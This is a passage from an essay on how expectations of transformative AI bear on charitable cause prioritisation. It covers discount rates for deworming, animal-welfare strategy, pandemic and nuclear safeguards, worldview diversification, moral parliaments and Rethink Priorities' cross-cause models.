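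Transformative AI would be that kind of change, and *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that 1.4 points left too little room for it. Ajeya Cotra had recently estimated a 50 per cent chance of its arrival by 2040, which was 18 years away at the time. If the chance is the same every year, that is 3.8 per cent a year from AI alone. Raising the total rate from 4 to 7 per cent would cut the estimated value of the deworming charities by 45 to 46 per cent. A dollar of income that arrives in 20 years counts for 46 cents at 4 per cent and 26 cents at 7. By the same method, Ord's forecast of a 50 per cent chance by 2038 gives about 5.6 per cent a year.

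Others who checked the figure wanted a smaller change or none. Sanjay Joshi, with reviewers at the charity evaluator SoGive, put the yearly risk at 2.3 per cent, which would cut deworming's value by about 15 per cent, but said the estimate could easily change. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* tentatively kept 1.4 per cent because it roughly matched other estimates.

These calculations probably overstate how much AI would reduce the benefits of global health programs. A commenter on the 2022 post argued that transformative AI might take years to affect the poorest countries, so the calculations should use a lower figure than the chance that it has been invented. The post's author agreed that this weakened the conclusion. For example, a farm worker in Malawi may keep earning a little more because of pills he took as a boy, long after AI research has been automated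 elsewhere.

GiveWell also handles the risk inconsistently. It applies its 4 per cent rate to future earnings but not to deaths averted, although the later years of a saved life depend just as much on the world surviving. Joshi complained about this. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) collected expert evaluations of Rethink Priorities' review, and the evaluators disagreed about how to discount health benefits. If an event with a 1.4 per cent yearly chance always killed the child in the first example, her 60 expected years would fall to about 41. The right correction is much smaller, since most political and economic upheavals would leave her alive, but leaving it out still overstates the value of bed nets relative to deworming.

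AI could also change what future earnings depend on. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) examines what keeps poor countries poor. AI seems most useful against disease, bad harvests and unreliable weather forecasts, but it may do harm elsewhere. Countries have most reliably grown rich by moving farm workers into factories that export cheap goods, and automation in rich countries removes the reason to put those factories in poor ones. AI also threatens call centres and basic coding, which some economists had hoped would replace factories as a route to growth. Governments that can use AI to watch everyone cheaply also have less need to keep their citizens prosperous.

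Even without a catastrophe, dewormed children who cannot find work as adults would gain less income than deworming's supporters expect, though they would still be healthier. Like the discount rate, this worry therefore weakens the case for programmes that raise wages more than the case for programmes that prevent deaths.

How much this matters depends on how fast AI changes the economy, and economists disagree widely. Rethink Priorities cites a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by 0.71 to 1.1 per cent over a decade, while optimistic forecasts put the gain at 7 per cent or more. If he is right, traditional health programmes keep nearly all their value, but his estimate is two years old, which is a long time in this field. At the other extreme, Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals, takes seriously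 the possibility that explosive growth could make ending global poverty technically possible, provided someone distributes the gains.

That call offers $10–30 million. Coefficient Giving thinks AI could be transformative in the coming years, but admits in the call that the vast majority of its work on health, science and economic growth "isn't focused on that possibility". It wants research on whether funders should give health more weight relative to income, and on which projects to drop because AI will speed them up. It also wants people to start work on things that take years to prepare, such as clinical trial sites in poor countries. If AI designs drugs much faster, trials, regulation and delivery will delay their use.

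A much larger sum went to ordinary programmes. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the year's commitment would rise from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because Coefficient Giving expected more money from other donors later, much of it dependent on volatile assets. AI was a "secondary factor", because if it goes safely it could make the world much richer and leave less for donors to do, so money set aside for global health does more good now than in ten years.

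Someone who holds a fixed sum for poor countries and expects abundance in the 2030s should hurry to spend it, which is nearly the reverse of the claim that AI makes global health pointless. The drawback is that good opportunities run out. To spend faster, Coefficient Giving halved its standard for health grants, from about $50 for each healthy year of life saved to $100. That change has a far larger effect than a one-in-ten chance of extinction, which reduced the value of the bed net by 9 per cent. However, the argument only covers when to spend money already meant for health, not how much of a budget should go to health.

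Spending quickly can conflict with preparing for AI. The first favours bed nets and vaccines, which charities can deliver at once, while the second favours trial sites and tax systems that may be useless if AI progress stalls. Rethink Priorities wants some of both, and warns against ranking an AI tool above an older programme just because the tool is new. Diagnostic software, for example, does little for a clinic that has no medicine and no staff trained to use the software.

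### Farmed animals and the values of AI

Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025) concluded in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* that the animal welfare field did not yet need radical changes, but that it should heavily discount any result that takes ten years or more to help an animal. They wrote the review to advise Anima International, an animal charity. They spent only two or three days on it, came to the subject from AI rather than animal advocacy, and asked readers to treat their views as best guesses.

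Vaintrob and West divide the future into a fairly normal period and a transformed one, and doubt that most of today's achievements will carry over. A company that has pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens may not keep its pledge, or may no longer exist, once AI has transformed the economy. One estimate of Anima's work in Poland used a median of 37 years before such pledges stopped being relevant. In a rough alternative that allowed for AI, Vaintrob and West got a median of nine years.

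They also suggest a rule of thumb, a penalty of about 10 per cent for every year of delay. Under this rule, the hypothetical cage ban that starts in year 5 keeps about 31 per cent of the original 15 years, compared with about 48 per cent if it started in year 1. Getting the same reform four years sooner therefore raises its expected value by about half, which is a strong reason to press for short deadlines even if that means accepting weaker terms.

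A commenter objected to writing off everything after the transformation and listed six ways the world might look in 2050. In three of them, a cage-free pledge by McDonald's no longer matters, for example because people have uploaded their minds or eat cultivated meat. In the other three, the pledge still matters because McDonald's survives a radical change, AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, or AI never arrives. West replied that even futures that sound normal are probably stranger than people imagine, and that he was claiming only that advocates shouldn't assume a pledge keeps its value. The disagreement matters because if half the benefit survives the transformation in year 8, the cage ban keeps nine of its 15 years instead of three.

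Within the normal period, Vaintrob and West favour using AI to improve existing campaigns and raising money from people who have invested in AI. They are sceptical of campaigns against the use of AI on farms because the projects they heard about would take years to pay off.

They put most hope for the transformed period in stopping bad decisions that would be hard to undo. For example, American law instructs the Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products. A law like that, perhaps enforced by AI, could keep farms running after people had stopped eating what the farms produce. An international agreement that protected "historical practices" could have a similar effect. But they knew of no concrete opportunity to prevent such a decision, and did not recommend spending much until someone found one. They also suspected that advocates who care about the distant future should think more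 about wild animals, since machines may replace farm animals as tractors replaced oxen, while people may keep nature for sentimental reasons.

Many animal advocates want to influence how AI models behave. Developers write documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. Advocates can ask for wording that covers "sentient beings" as well as humans, or write tests that developers might train on. If future models inherit these values and make important decisions, a few sentences written now could affect an enormous number of animals.

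Each step of that argument can fail. A company may train its next model very differently, or drop the change when customers complain that the model refuses requests such as how to cook veal. Competition may matter more than values, as it does for farmers today, whose feelings about hens have little effect on what supermarkets will pay. Narrow values may also do damage, since an AI that had learned detailed rules about treating farmed hens well might keep hen farming going when it would otherwise have ended. Vaintrob and West prefer general concern for other beings to specific rules, and would not take money from promising projects to pay for either.

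A commenter on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a 2025 discussion, suggested that animal advocates should instead plan for a future with transformative AI, because it may be the only one that offers any prospect of a large reduction in suffering. The commenter argued that persuading people to stop eating animals is so hard that the future without AI looks terrible for animals. *A list of feasible transformative AI x animals interventions* proposes, among other things, making animal welfare look credible and politically neutral to people in technology, but acknowledges that AI might not keep those people's values or might favour the wrong animals.

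The commenter is right that a bad default raises the stakes of changing it, but someone still has to find a way to change it that works. Vaintrob and West make this point about farm animals, because people sometimes cite the vast numbers of them in the future to justify projects with almost no chance of success. They want a specific reason to think a project will help, because with so much uncertainty it could just as easily do harm.

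### Pandemics and nuclear war

Cage bans and wage gains lose value as advanced AI gets closer, but protection against other disasters may become more valuable because AI could make those disasters more likely. Clatterbuck gave the example of controlling ingredients for biological weapons, and other safeguards would become more valuable for the same reason. Companies that sell DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks would slow a new airborne disease.

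Suppose that the chance of an engineered pandemic is normally 0.1 per cent a year, and that AI raises it to 1 per cent a year from year 3 to year 8, after which new defences bring it down again. A safeguard that halves the risk would reduce it by half a percentage point a year, or 2.5 points over the five years. Without AI, the same safeguard would reduce it by only a quarter of a point over those years. If the safeguard is ready only in year 6, the reduction falls from 2.5 points to one. As with hens, timing matters, but here the safeguard has to be in place before the danger starts to have its full effect.

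AI can also reduce the value of the safeguard. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in year 8, people gain much less from surviving a pandemic in year 5, as with the child and the bed net. With these invented numbers, the safeguard is still worth several times as much as in a world without AI. Defenders will have AI too, and it may design vaccines quickly, but Coefficient Giving expects laboratory work, trials, regulatory review and manufacturing to speed up much less. A donor who believes that should fund factories and trial networks ahead of vaccine design, and start now.

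AI would affect nuclear risk mostly by changing how governments behave, since the weapons already exist. Nuclear-armed countries avoid attacking one another partly because some of the victim's missiles would survive to strike back. Software that could locate hidden submarines and mobile launchers would weaken this deterrent. A government that expected AI to give a rival permanent military superiority might also be tempted to act first. Hotlines between capitals, and rules that keep launch decisions with people, could be unusually valuable if AI advances quickly. Experts in arms inspections might also help design an AI treaty.

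AI would have to raise the nuclear risk a great deal to make it as large as the risk from AI itself. If Ord's estimate for nuclear weapons were doubled, the risk from AI would still be 50 times as high on his figures. If the two problems were equally solvable, an extra dollar would do as much good against nuclear war as against AI risk only if nuclear work received about a fiftieth as much money. Someone who works on nuclear risk therefore has a good case that AI makes her job more important, but a weaker case that it makes her job the most important.

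### Adjustments and excuses

A commenter on Clatterbuck's essay worried that specialists will adjust their existing work instead of asking whether another cause does more good. People who favour an exclusive focus on AI can raise the same worry about these proposals. For example, a hen campaigner might conclude that her work is still worthwhile if she does it faster, and a malaria expert might conclude that AI is a reason to spend more on malaria.

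There is some reason to suspect that short timelines are being used to justify work people already favoured. Coefficient Giving's argument about AI supports faster spending, but Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, which supplies the money, had long wanted to spend faster. The fund for preparing global health for AI is only 1 to 3 per cent of the size of the year's gift to GiveWell's programmes. *A list of feasible transformative AI x animals interventions* says that one of its proposals would appeal even to people who don't think transformative AI is important, and raises the question of whether "that should make us suspicious".

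But some of these adjustments changed plans, which an excuse normally doesn't do. Vaintrob and West told animal groups to drop several projects that advocates had been promoting because of AI, and to count a long-lasting pledge for a fraction of its former value. Neither of them worked on animal welfare, so they had no campaign to defend. Coefficient Giving openly stated its backers' preference and did not present AI as the main reason for the $1 billion. These adjustments also address narrower questions than the critics want answered. Vaintrob and West deliberately did not compare animal welfare with other causes, so their advice is useful to someone who has already chosen animal welfare but does not justify that choice.

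Some of the reluctance to switch to AI safety comes from a lack of relevant skills. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* is by a biologist who works on lung disease and has pledged to give away part of their income. The biologist argues for giving to global health quickly, because if superintelligence goes badly, they won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need the help much. They add that they have neither the technical skills nor the conviction about policy to do anything about AI safety.

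Someone who lacks the skills to work on AI has a good reason to keep working on lungs, but she could still donate to AI projects, because money can pay for somebody else's skills. Lack of conviction is a stronger reason not to donate. A donor who can't tell which AI projects help, and suspects that some do harm, may reasonably prefer bed nets, whose results arrive next year. To show that this isn't an excuse, she would have to spend some time trying to find out which projects help.

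## How worldview diversification works and the case for it

A small donor who can't tell which projects help has to pick one and risk being wrong. A funder with billions of dollars can instead back several options at once. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, called this worldview diversification. Its defenders have to explain why a funder who cares only about impact wouldn't put all its money into the option that looks best.

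### Comparisons that evidence cannot settle

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) begins with comparisons that depend on questions nobody can currently answer. The clearest example compares saving human lives with improving the lives of hens. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to get companies to stop using caged hens spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life is 25 per cent better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years of life, at one cent each.

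Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's should conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. Someone who values the person's year 100 times as much should conclude that they do 100 times as much good, and someone who thinks hens don't matter should conclude that they do none. The two charities do equal good per dollar only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and Karnofsky thought the true ratio was unlikely to be so close to that figure. One charity is therefore probably far better than the other, but no trial can show which. He thought the same was true of work on global catastrophes, whose value depends heavily on how much the distant future matters and whether anyone can influence it.

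Karnofsky couldn't defend diversification as a way of playing safe, because he wanted Open Philanthropy to be risk neutral, which means maximising expected good and accepting a high chance of failure. Investors spread their money because they can go bankrupt, but he saw no equivalent disaster for a funder whose grants achieve nothing. The obvious strategy for a risk-neutral funder is to make a best guess and put all the money behind it. If a worldview has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and its best grants would then do 10,000 times as much good as any other worldview's, those grants still do 100 times as much good in expectation.

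### When splitting does more good

Karnofsky argued that a funder should still split its money among worldviews under two conditions. It must be deeply unsure which worldview to act on, so that more thought might change its choice, and returns must fall steeply as it spends more on any single worldview.

Karnofsky was unsure about the calculations as well as the answers. Some people say that focusing on the far future is best even if there is a 99 per cent chance that their arguments are wrong, because so much is at stake if they are right. He thought this left them no realistic way of changing their minds. All things considered, including doubts about how to model expected value, he put the plausible worldviews "in the same ballpark of expected value".

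He guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, and that beyond that point, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Cash transfers to poor people were an exception, because their returns hardly fall.

Suppose there are ten worldviews, and $10 million does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. A funder with $100 million does 14 units of good by dividing it equally, but only 10 by giving it all to the best worldview, because ten times the money does only twice the good there. If returns diminish at this rate in every worldview, the ideal division gives the best one just over half the money and each of the others about 5 per cent, for a total of 15.7 units.

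Karnofsky then supposed that the estimates contain mistakes, and that one unknown worldview is really worth 1,000 units while another is worth nothing. In that case, an equal split does at least 1,008 units of good, while betting everything on the favourite does about 208 in expectation.

The mistakes help diversification so much because he made the possible surprise equally large for every worldview. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being the one worth 1,000 units, which raises the favourite's expected value from 5 to 104 and that of each other worldview from 1 to about 101, nearly eliminating the fivefold lead. If the surprise were proportional to the original estimate, so that the favourite might be worth 5,000 and the others 1,000, the lead would still be fivefold. Uncertainty therefore favours splitting only when it narrows the gap between the expected values.

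Karnofsky accepted that his argument works only for worldviews of roughly similar expected value, and that if one worldview's is several orders of magnitude higher, the difference probably outweighs diminishing returns. He didn't think diversification made sense for someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest, or for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

### What people would agree to in advance

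Karnofsky's other main argument does not require a common measure of good. Some people care about animals as much as about humans and others don't care about them at all, and learning more might never bring the two groups to agree. Karnofsky imagined such people deciding how a rich member of the group should spend money, before any of them knew who would be rich. He called this a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, compares the idea to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to split the winnings.

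Suppose ten friends each have a different favourite cause and an equal chance of winning a prize. Without an agreement, each friend's cause has a one-in-ten chance of getting the whole prize. If they agree to split it equally, every cause is certain to get a tenth. On Karnofsky's rough curve, a tenth of the money does half as much good as all of it, so the agreement halves the good done for the winner's cause. Before the draw, though, each friend can expect the agreement to do five times as much good for their cause as the gamble would.

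Each friend counts only the good done for their own cause, so the agreement appeals to all of them even if one friend's cause has trillions of future lives at stake. But in the story, the friends want different things. Two people might both want to save as many people now alive as possible but disagree about whether AI is likely to kill them. The story doesn't describe them well, because they disagree about the facts rather than the goal.

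### Staff, reputation and a record of successes

Karnofsky also listed practical benefits, which matter most to an organisation with staff and a public reputation. A funder that keeps specialists in several fields can expand quickly in any of them if it changes its mind. He expected his views to change again, since he had recently written about three important questions on which he had changed his mind. He thought one full-time specialist, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give feedback, would provide most of the benefit in each cause.

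Breadth also makes a funder useful to more people. If Open Philanthropy had funded only its best guess at the most important cause, it could have advised only donors who agreed. A journalist who sees grants for malaria and prison reform as well as AI safety is also less likely to suspect odd motives.

A funder that diversifies also learns more about its own judgement. Karnofsky thought much of Open Philanthropy's work, including its work on AI, would more likely than not have no impact. A funder with one such bet can't tell bad luck from bad judgement. If it makes ten independent bets, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, it has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But Karnofsky noted that Open Philanthropy's bets were few and shared some reasoning, which limits what it can learn from them.

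These benefits justify keeping some presence in several fields, but they don't determine how large each budget should be, because a few million dollars a year can pay for a specialist and some good grants.

### Buckets of money

Karnofsky discussed the size of the budgets in a January 2018 update on how Open Philanthropy chose between causes. He distinguished three main worldviews. Under the long-termist worldview, a funder judges grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-term future. Under the "near-termist, human-centric" worldview, it judges them by their benefits to people, perhaps those it could observe within about 50 years. Under the "near-termist, animal-inclusive" worldview, it also counts benefits to animals, and gives most of the relevant fish, birds and mammals at least 1 per cent of a human's moral weight.

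Each worldview would have its own budget and its own standard for grants. A funder can then change its standard for health grants, as Coefficient Giving did in 2026, without working out how those grants compare with grants for AI safety.

The alternative was to put everything on one scale and weight each view by its probability. If a chicken is equally likely to matter 1 per cent as much as a person or not at all, it counts for 0.5 per cent as much as a person. Helping 300,000 chickens would then be better than helping 1,000 people, but helping 100,000 would be worse.

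But the answer depends on whether the funder measures value in people or in hens. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a person is worth 100 hens or a million hens. If she fixes a person's value at 1, a hen is worth about 0.005 on average, so a person is worth about 200 hens. If she fixes a hen's value at 1, a person is worth about 500,000 hens on average. On the 2016 cost figures, the hen campaigns do 50 times as much good as bed nets by the first calculation and a fiftieth as much by the second, although her beliefs are the same in both. Karnofsky found it more natural to use the person as the unit, but he knew of no clear principle for choosing.

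Karnofsky was also drawn to a rule for funding exceptional opportunities. Suppose cage-free campaigns achieve the equivalent of 5 years of human life improvement per dollar, while GiveWell's charities need $500 to achieve one year. A funder then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would achieve 2 million years for $1 million. The treatment is a thousand times as cost-effective as the usual health grant but less than half as cost-effective as the hen campaigns. A funder who compared all grants on a single scale would turn it down, but he thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

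He expected the size of each bucket to depend on several considerations. One was credence, which he suggested could be the probability that the funder would endorse a worldview after long reflection. Another was what he called "total value at stake". If a funder gives worldview A 80 per cent credence and worldview B 20 per cent, but B's opportunities would be 1,000 times as good if B were right, there is a case for giving B more than its credence suggests. He expected to compromise between credence and value at stake.

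He also proposed "fairness agreements", which extend the lottery story. He pictured the long-termist and near-termist worldviews as two people who make a deal before either knows how dangerous the century will be. If the risk of civilisation's permanent collapse turns out to be above some level, the long-termist gets extra money, and if it is below some lower level, the near-termist does. A funder that now knows more about the risks can honour the deal the two would have made. Karnofsky thought such a deal would favour the long-termist buckets, because work on catastrophic risks was neglected and, given his views on transformative AI, the present looked like an unusually good time to influence the future.

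He tentatively expected to recommend at least half of all the money for long-termist work and about a tenth for "straightforward charity" through GiveWell. He had doubts about the population ethics behind the long-termist work. Some of his board colleagues felt they would worry much more about deceiving themselves without a significant amount of straightforward charity. Tuna and Moskovitz would make the final decision. At the end of the year, Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* still listed worldview diversification among the ideas to refine before annual giving grew much more.

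### What the mathematics requires

Karnofsky gave no formula, but a simple model shows how much each consideration can do. Suppose a funder spends *x*₁ on one cause and *x*₂ on another, and cause *i* yields *wᵢ*√*xᵢ* units of good, where *wᵢ* says how much the funder expects money to achieve there. With square-root returns, four times the money does twice the good. The extra good from the next dollar is

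*wᵢ* ÷ (2√*xᵢ*)

The best split makes this equal for both causes, since otherwise the funder could do more good by moving a dollar from one to the other. Setting the two expressions equal gives

*x*₁ ÷ *x*₂ = (*w*₁ ÷ *w*₂)²

Each cause gets money in proportion to the square of its *w*. A cause with ten times the expected stakes of the other gets 100 times as much money, or 99 per cent of the budget. Returns may diminish faster. If they are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, the next dollar does *wᵢ* ÷ *xᵢ* good and each cause gets money in proportion to *w*. The cause with the higher stakes then gets 91 per cent. Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does twice the good implies returns between these two cases.

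| Expected stakes, larger cause to smaller | Share of larger cause, logarithmic returns | Share if ten times the money does twice the good | Share, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 73% | 80% |
| 5 to 1 | 83% | 91% | 96% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 96% | 99% |
| 250 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.96% | 99.998% |

So diminishing returns can justify a substantial split when the stakes are close, especially among many causes. But with two causes, a tenfold difference in stakes leaves the lower-stakes one with less than a tenth of the money. It gets even that much partly because, on these curves, the first few dollars in any cause do an extremely large amount of good per dollar. In practice, even the first grant in a weak field may do less good than the last grant in a strong one, in which case the weak field gets nothing.

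The model accounts for uncertainty through *w*, which is the funder's credence in a worldview multiplied by the good that money would do if that worldview were right. In Karnofsky's example, *w* is 0.8 × 1 for worldview A and 0.2 × 1,000 for worldview B, a ratio of 1 to 250. With logarithmic returns, B gets 99.6 per cent of the money, although the funder thinks A is four times as likely to be right.

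Now suppose the funder first scales the stakes so that spending the whole budget well counts as 1 unit of good on each worldview. The factor of 1,000 drops out, and *w* becomes 0.8 and 0.2. With logarithmic returns the split matches the funder's credences exactly, so B gets 20 per cent. Square-root returns favour the likelier worldview more strongly, and B gets about 6 per cent. The funder's beliefs and the rate at which returns fall are unchanged, so the scaling rule alone cut B's share from nearly everything to a fifth or less.

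An even split between two worldviews requires equal stakes after scaling as well as equal credences. A funder might give both worldviews equal credence but leave the stakes unscaled, with one having ten times as much at stake as the other. If returns grow with the square root of spending, that worldview will get 99 per cent of the budget.

Scaling prevents a worldview from winning just because it involves the largest numbers. As in the example of the person and the hens, when there is no agreed unit, the claim that one worldview has a thousand times more at stake may come only from the choice of unit. But scaling also discards real differences. If two worldviews differ only over how likely an AI catastrophe is, they already measure good in the same unit, human lives, and the funder has no reason to scale them. Whether to scale therefore depends largely on whether a person who puts AI first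 disagrees with other donors about values or about facts.

Worldviews can also be scaled in several ways. Karnofsky mentioned giving every worldview the same variance, so that the available options differ by the same typical amount under each. Different scaling rules can split the budget differently, and a funder has to choose one before evidence about malaria or AI can determine the split.

### Moral parliaments

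In 2009, Nick Bostrom, working with Toby Ord, proposed a related way of handling moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide.

Majority voting would let a theory with 51 per cent of the seats win every vote. Bostrom therefore suggested that delegates negotiate as if each motion's chance of passing equalled its share of the votes, even though the motion with the most votes actually wins. Delegates for a theory with 40 per cent of the seats can then bargain with their votes.

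Suppose a foundation gives 60 per cent credence to a view that puts AI first and 40 per cent to one that puts animals first. It must decide who gets a large grant and whether its endowment should hold shares in meat companies. The AI delegates care a great deal about the grant and hardly at all about the shares, so they can give way on the shares in return for the animal delegates' votes on the grant. Both sides do better than if a lottery had settled each question.

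The number of seats a theory gets depends only on credence in it, not on how much its adherents think is at stake. How much a delegate cares affects only which questions it will give way on. The design therefore has a built-in scaling rule that protects a minority view, however high the stakes are according to other views.

### What Rethink Priorities' models found

Scaling matters less if the unscaled gap between causes is smaller than people assume. From 2023, Rethink Priorities tested that assumption in a series of reports called CURVE ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"). According to Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, the series aimed to consider alternatives to maximising expected value and to check whether maximising expected value really supports putting existential risk first.

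Clatterbuck (2024) described the results in a talk, *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*. Laura Duffy, a colleague, had counted only the next three generations, or 120 to 180 years, and assumed a population like today's. She varied the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the size of the effect. Researchers on existential risk typically say that an effective project cuts the risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars.

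Duffy found that bed nets are roughly as cost-effective as existential risk projects that achieve less than about 1.5 basis points. Projects that do much better than that are 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as the nets, and even very generous assumptions raised the lead to only about a hundredfold. Clatterbuck found that campaigns for caged hens did at least as well as work on existential risk in every scenario she considered plausible. That result relies on Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how intensely hens can feel, although she said that even with lower estimates, existential risk work did much better in only a couple of scenarios.

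Projects that can backfire lose much of their value in these models. In one of Duffy's scenarios, a project has a 20 per cent chance of having any effect, and a 55 per cent chance that any effect is good. Suppose the project would cut extinction risk by 10 basis points per billion dollars if it succeeded, and would raise the risk by as much if it backfired. Its expected reduction would then be only 0.2 basis points per billion. This is slightly too little to match a health charity, which requires cutting the risk by 2.4 in a million for $100 million, or 0.24 basis points per billion.

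Arvo Muñoz Morán, another colleague, modelled the long-run future under different assumptions about growth and risk. If today's dangers pass and value then grows with the cube of time, the future is worth 110 million times as much as it would be if risk and value per period stayed constant. A funder that counts stakes in full therefore relies on an assumption that can change its answer by eight orders of magnitude.

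The reports on risk aversion show that it isn't a general argument for breadth. Clatterbuck said that risk-averse models sometimes favour work on existential risk more strongly than expected value does and sometimes favour global health. Which cause they favour depends on what the donor wants to avoid. Someone who fears that her own money will achieve nothing avoids long shots, while someone who fears the worst outcomes for the world pays more to prevent extinction.

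Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, shows both effects. It discounts the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for instance by squaring it. The donor could pay for operations that certainly save 10 people or for research that saves 50 in expectation. Squaring the research's one-in-a-hundred chance of success cuts its value to half a life, so the rule favours the operations. The same rule can also make improving humanity's chance of survival more valuable. If that chance is 90 per cent and a project raises it to 90.1 per cent, the squared chance rises from 0.81 to about 0.8118, so the project is worth 1.8 times as much as it would be to someone who maximised expected value.

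An ambiguity-averse donor, who dislikes acting on unknown probabilities, has another reason to avoid speculative projects. When Rethink Priorities compared options by their effects over the next few generations, corporate campaigns for chickens did unusually well across theories because they were never the worst option. Rethink Priorities still calculates expected value but now checks the results against theories of this kind.

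The series also considered moral views that don't add up benefits across people. One is contractualism, which asks whether a choice could be justified to each person it affects. Rethink Priorities' *The CURVE Sequence* suggests that donors who hold this view might measure "strength-adjusted moral claims addressed per dollar spent". A programme that lowers everyone's chance of dying by 2.4 in a million may save as many lives in expectation as bed nets, but it does very little for any one person, whereas a net can make a much larger difference to a child in a village with severe malaria. Contractualism therefore favours the surest health work, even if other work has a higher expected value. The review *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* found the series useful but inconclusive, and called for more research before deciding that existential risk shouldn't be effective altruism's top priority.

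In May 2026, Rethink Priorities used a model that combines many of these elements to launch the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and spreads them across funds for health, animals and catastrophic risks. The model has 14 worldviews, each with its own credence, moral weights, attitude to risk and weights for benefits at different dates. It combines the worldviews in nine ways, drawing on the organisation's earlier work on moral parliaments, and averages the results. With an assumed budget of $200 million, the resulting allocation gives 46 per cent to animal welfare. The first round actually distributed a little over $700,000, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*.

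Staff confirmed to a reader that the model gives projects on catastrophic risks very large scores if the weight on benefits more than 500 years away is meaningfully above zero. But five of the 14 worldviews, with 30 per cent of the credence, ignore everything after 100 years, so these scores can't determine the whole budget. A highly risk-averse donor who cares about the far future might even avoid some of these projects for fear of making the long-run future permanently worse.

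Another reader doubted that so much should go to animals when AI is progressing so quickly. The staff had already cut the value of all work outside AI by 40 per cent, a figure one of them chose after informally asking several people, some of them at AI companies. They reported that a 90 per cent cut would not move much more money to AI and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, since the cut also applies to pandemics and nuclear war. They attributed this to the way attitudes to risk interact with diminishing returns and the methods of combining worldviews. Someone who thinks the fund should give far more to AI would therefore achieve more by challenging the credences and the rules for combining worldviews than by arguing for shorter timelines.

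### What Coefficient Giving says now

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, it published a new account of the method, *Worldview Diversification*, which lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive worldview. The catastrophic risk worldview covers harm to people alive now as well as the loss of humanity's potential. Scientific progress is now a worldview, whereas in 2018 Karnofsky justified a budget for science mainly by its practical benefits to the organisation.

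The order of the arguments has changed too. Karnofsky began in 2016 with expected value and diminishing returns, and doubted how much sense it made to add up good across worldviews. Coefficient Giving now gives moral philosophy as its most compelling reason. It thinks worldviews are often incommensurable, meaning that there is no obvious shared scale for measuring them, because people disagree about what kind of thing matters as well as how much. It admits that this is controversial.

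Coefficient Giving generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, without converting them to a single measure. In the terms of the model above, it has moved towards scaled stakes and away from the compromise with "total value at stake" that Karnofsky expected in 2018. It accepts that it will fail to maximise impact by any single standard, and people who put AI first object to this.

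It doesn't claim to have a precise formula for the split, and it still thinks that smaller donors, or those with more conviction, can sensibly focus on one area. It also says it may someday conclude that one worldview overwhelmingly dominates, and might then choose differently. Since it doesn't compare worldviews on a single scale, larger estimates of what is at stake in AI probably wouldn't persuade it on their own. It would have to become much more confident in the worldview itself, or decide that the disagreement is about facts after all.

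## Whether spreading across causes weakens the work on AI

People who put AI first object to Coefficient Giving's method because a dollar that goes to bed nets or hen welfare can't also go to AI work. Their complaint is also about talent, attention and what the public hears.

### Why a small donor should choose one charity

The economist Steven Landsburg argued against splitting donations twelve years before Giving What We Can began, and he had no particular cause in mind. *Giving your all* (Landsburg, 1997), a column for the online magazine Slate, considers a donor who gives $100 to the anti-poverty charity CARE today and plans to give $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. By choosing CARE first, she has judged that it makes better use of $100. Her gift hardly changes the number of hungry children, so CARE should still be the better use of her second $100.

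Landsburg then imagined telling her that he was about to give $100 to CARE himself. She would probably still give to CARE first. But his $100 does exactly what hers does, so her own first gift is no reason to switch to the cancer charity either. He concluded that people who spread small gifts do so mostly because they enjoy having helped many charities.

The mathematics is short. Let *U*(*x*, *y*, *z*) be the good that three charities do with budgets of *x*, *y* and *z*. A donor adds Δ*x*, Δ*y* and Δ*z*, which sum to the amount she has decided to give. If her gifts are small compared with the budgets, the good they do is approximately

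(∂*U*/∂*x*)Δ*x* + (∂*U*/∂*y*)Δ*y* + (∂*U*/∂*z*)Δ*z*

Each fraction is the good the next dollar does at one charity. The gift does the most good when all of it goes to the charity with the largest fraction.

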